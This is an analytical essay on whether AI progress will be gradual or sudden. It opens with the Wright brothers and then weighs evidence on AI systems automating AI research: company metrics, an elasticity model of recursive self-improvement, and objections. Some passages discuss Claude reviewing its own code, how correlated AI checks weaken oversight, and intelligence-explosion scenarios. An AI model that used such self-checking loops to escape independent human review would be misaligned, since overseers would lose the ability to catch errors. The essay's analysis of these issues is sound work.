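That autumn they built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. They cut model wings a few inches long from sheet metal and mounted them on balances made from bicycle spokes and old hacksaw blades. In about two months they tried up to 200 shapes and measured several dozen carefully. The best wings were longer and narrower than the ones they had been using.

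They built their 1902 glider from these results, and it flew well except that it sometimes slid sideways into the ground. The tunnel tests had given them no information about steering, so they solved that problem on the full-size glider by making its fixed tail movable, then made hundreds of glides. The wing measurements also helped them design propellers, which they treated as rotating wings. In December 1903 they flew a powered aeroplane. The first flight lasted 12 seconds and the longest lasted 59.

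Yudkowsky gives the wind tunnel as an example of a secret that lets one group pull ahead. He also says the Wrights had no earlier prototype that flew 80% slower. That is true of their powered aircraft, but they had already learned to steer on gliders that carried a person. The gliders were small steps that were useful to the brothers, even though no customer would have bought one. Foresight let the brothers take most of their steps on cheap models and out of public view, so their progress looked more sudden to outsiders than it did to them.

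Cheap models can also mislead. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896. He then built a full-size version with government money, but it fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. The Wrights used their models to measure one property that carried over well to a full-size wing, and tested the rest on gliders.

### Applying the record to AI

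Given the 38 trends, it is unreasonable to assume either that AI progress must be smooth or that a jump is the normal outcome. But they provide little evidence of how likely a jump is. Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concern AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years' worth of progress.

Ten years is also a poor threshold for a technology that changes this fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a one-year jump means tasks eight times as long. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump, though it could catch companies and governments unprepared. At that rate, a 100-year jump would be meaningless.

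Past technologies are more useful for finding places where smooth trends might have sudden effects. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted that the first such missile would break the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing by a huge margin. For AI, one could track how often a system makes a serious mistake and ask what error rate would let a company stop checking the system's work.

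Yudkowsky expects a jump mainly because an AI could help design a better AI. That reason is harder to test against this record, because bridges, ships and explosives can't help design their successors. The closest case in the sample is a chess program, but people still wrote its next version.

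## When AI systems do the designing

Moravec expected machines to take over more and more of the search for better designs, and counted on this to keep progress exponential. AI companies have now started to hand that search over to their systems, which could help by running far more trials than people can or by using better foresight to choose what to try next. AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's autoresearch were used to improve scores that people had chosen, but a whole research programme also requires deciding which problems are worth solving.

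### What the companies count

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This counts only the merged lines Anthropic can trace to Claude. The other lines include automatically generated files that no person wrote, so the figure probably understates Claude's share. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Counting lines gives less credit to a shorter program that does the same job, even though the shorter program is usually better.

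In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as code. It rated its AI research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where no person takes part. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. By this definition, Claude can lead a task that a person chose, so the 26% doesn't measure who decides what to work on.

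OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI next aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

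### More trials or better judgement

AI systems are already very good at improving a design when tests are quick and the goal is fixed. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs would not become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

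Another project left more of the choices to the agents. Anthropic asked them to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation.

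The agents designed all their own experiments, which takes some judgement. But if the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours on the problem, so the difference in results doesn't show whose choices were better. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using past research sessions in which people had worked with Claude. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

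These were all moments when the person had made a poor choice, which made it easier for the models to look good by comparison. When Anthropic used 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of better judgement, because the newer model faced the same kind of difficult moments, but it doesn't show that a model would choose better than a researcher over a whole project.

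### Why fourfold help doesn't mean fourfold progress

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also doubts such surveys, because its own research found that people answer similar questions inaccurately.

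Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is much lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company says that AI makes its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

Both estimates could be roughly right. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing code and studying results and six for waiting while models train. If AI makes the first part four times as fast, the project still takes seven days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Faster coding and analysis help less when each experiment has to wait for a computer, and a researcher who can tell which experiments to skip becomes more valuable.

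### When better AI speeds up AI research

Even a modest speedup could matter a lot if it grew by itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, concludes that even full automation of AI research might not be enough to cause one, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find.

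Their model starts with *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when training an AI system to the same level of ability takes half as much computation. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5. The important elasticity here is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in efficiency changes when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and computers held constant.

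Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and rises by 1 in a year, a growth rate of 100%. Its growth rate when it reaches 4 depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Yearly improvement at efficiency 4 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 200% |

When the elasticity is above 1, progress speeds up without any more people or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so companies have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady. AI adds another feedback loop, since better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help find better algorithms. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

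After some rearranging, the condition for acceleration becomes

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both are assumed to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

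With a return of 1, growth slows unless research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, 4.5 points roughly double it, which is just enough for the loop to sustain itself.

The actual gain was estimated by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain in the staff survey is correct and built up over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Progress would then slow unless companies kept adding people and computers, as they have been doing.

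### How firm the 9% and the 15% are

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the result. Their figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages together. If that estimate is used and research effort still triples, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

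The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on the fourfold gain from the staff survey, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean only about 4% per point. The survey also covers only people's output, while research needs computers as well. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate suggests, a fourfold gain in people's output raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

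But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%, above the threshold. The authors think the effect of each point has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. To find out whether the loop can sustain itself, companies would have to measure how much research speeds up with each new model, preferably by giving some teams the new model and others the old one.

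### Computers, data and people

Research could also run short of something that better AI models don't supply, most obviously computation. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computation for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. Nobody has reliably measured how well cleverer researchers can make up for fewer experiments. New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help much, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. Adding computers takes time, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

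Data could also hold models back. Filtering text for the first stage of training may be a one-time gain, because the bad pages are then gone. But developers can keep making new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may be able to help.

Even without these shortages, progress may come in spurts if AI can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and AI can speed up the part that takes 60 of them. Even if that part became instant, the other 40 hours would remain, so the run could be at most 2.5 times as fast. Some parts are also close to their limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can't get more than twice as fast on that chip.

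People are becoming a bottleneck too. Anthropic says its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tried this on past code, the automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot service. This is useful, but Claude reviewing code it wrote isn't the same as an independent check. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty changes, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% when they miss the same ones. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that errors will build up if similar models propose ideas, run the experiments and check the results. Building by small steps depends on tests that catch bad steps, so faster proposals help less if the tests get worse.

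Developers may also choose to keep some human checks. OpenAI has acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself (Fortune, 2026).

### Do ideas become too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would accelerate for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

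Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face this problem too, because the remaining ideas are just as hard to find whoever is looking. He accepts that computers are better than people at keeping track of a large body of earlier work, which is one of the things that slow human researchers. But a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement compounds over many rounds. If each round achieves 10% less than the one before, the twentieth achieves about 14% as much as the first.

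Thorstad's objection counts against Good's claim that an explosion would certainly follow. Acceleration is still possible, because AI might add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Cunningham examines whether AI's help is large enough to overcome this growing difficulty, which his model includes through the return to research. The history of drugs and chips can't settle the question, since neither industry's products could do most of its research. Thorstad also grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, so he objects mainly to the idea of rapid growth far beyond that level. Even if he is right, small steps could still lead to highly capable AI.

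### Refining old methods or finding new ones

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up progress considerably without having great ideas of its own. It says that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most of the work in between is making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This is close to Moravec's claim that the route needs no great theories. Anthropic also expects models' research judgement to improve, as other abilities they once lacked have. But it accepts that today's methods may never produce that judgement, in which case further progress might need a replacement for the Transformer.

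Jeannot worries that AI will produce many incremental results while breakthroughs become rarer. He suggests giving an AI only the science known up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. He doubts that current systems could, because they recombine what they have learned, while Einstein had to give up familiar ideas about space and time.

Recombining existing ideas can still produce important results, however. Jeannot himself mentions an OpenAI model that in May 2026 disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The model used existing tools from another branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. The Transformer also combined existing parts. So a system that can only recombine ideas may still make large advances in AI, if the remaining advances are also recombinations.

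The evidence from AI research is less encouraging so far. Four speedrun records credit an AI system, and METR rated none of them as deep. Prime Intellect's agents couldn't beat their baseline when they had to use only new ideas. A new kind of network may need years of work before it is worth using, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without knowing whether it will lead to other results.

Experts disagree about how much AI-run research could speed up AI progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes some participants who saw such research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools and others who thought it could lead to dramatic acceleration.

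One could adapt Jeannot's test to AI research by training a model only on text from before 2017 and asking it to improve on the language networks of the time. It might find the Transformer just by trying many combinations, because even a tiny Transformer beats an LSTM. A harder test would move the cutoff to 2000, when neural networks often lost to rival methods. An agent that kept whatever scored best would probably have dropped neural networks. To keep them, it would have needed a reason to expect them to improve with more data and faster computers.
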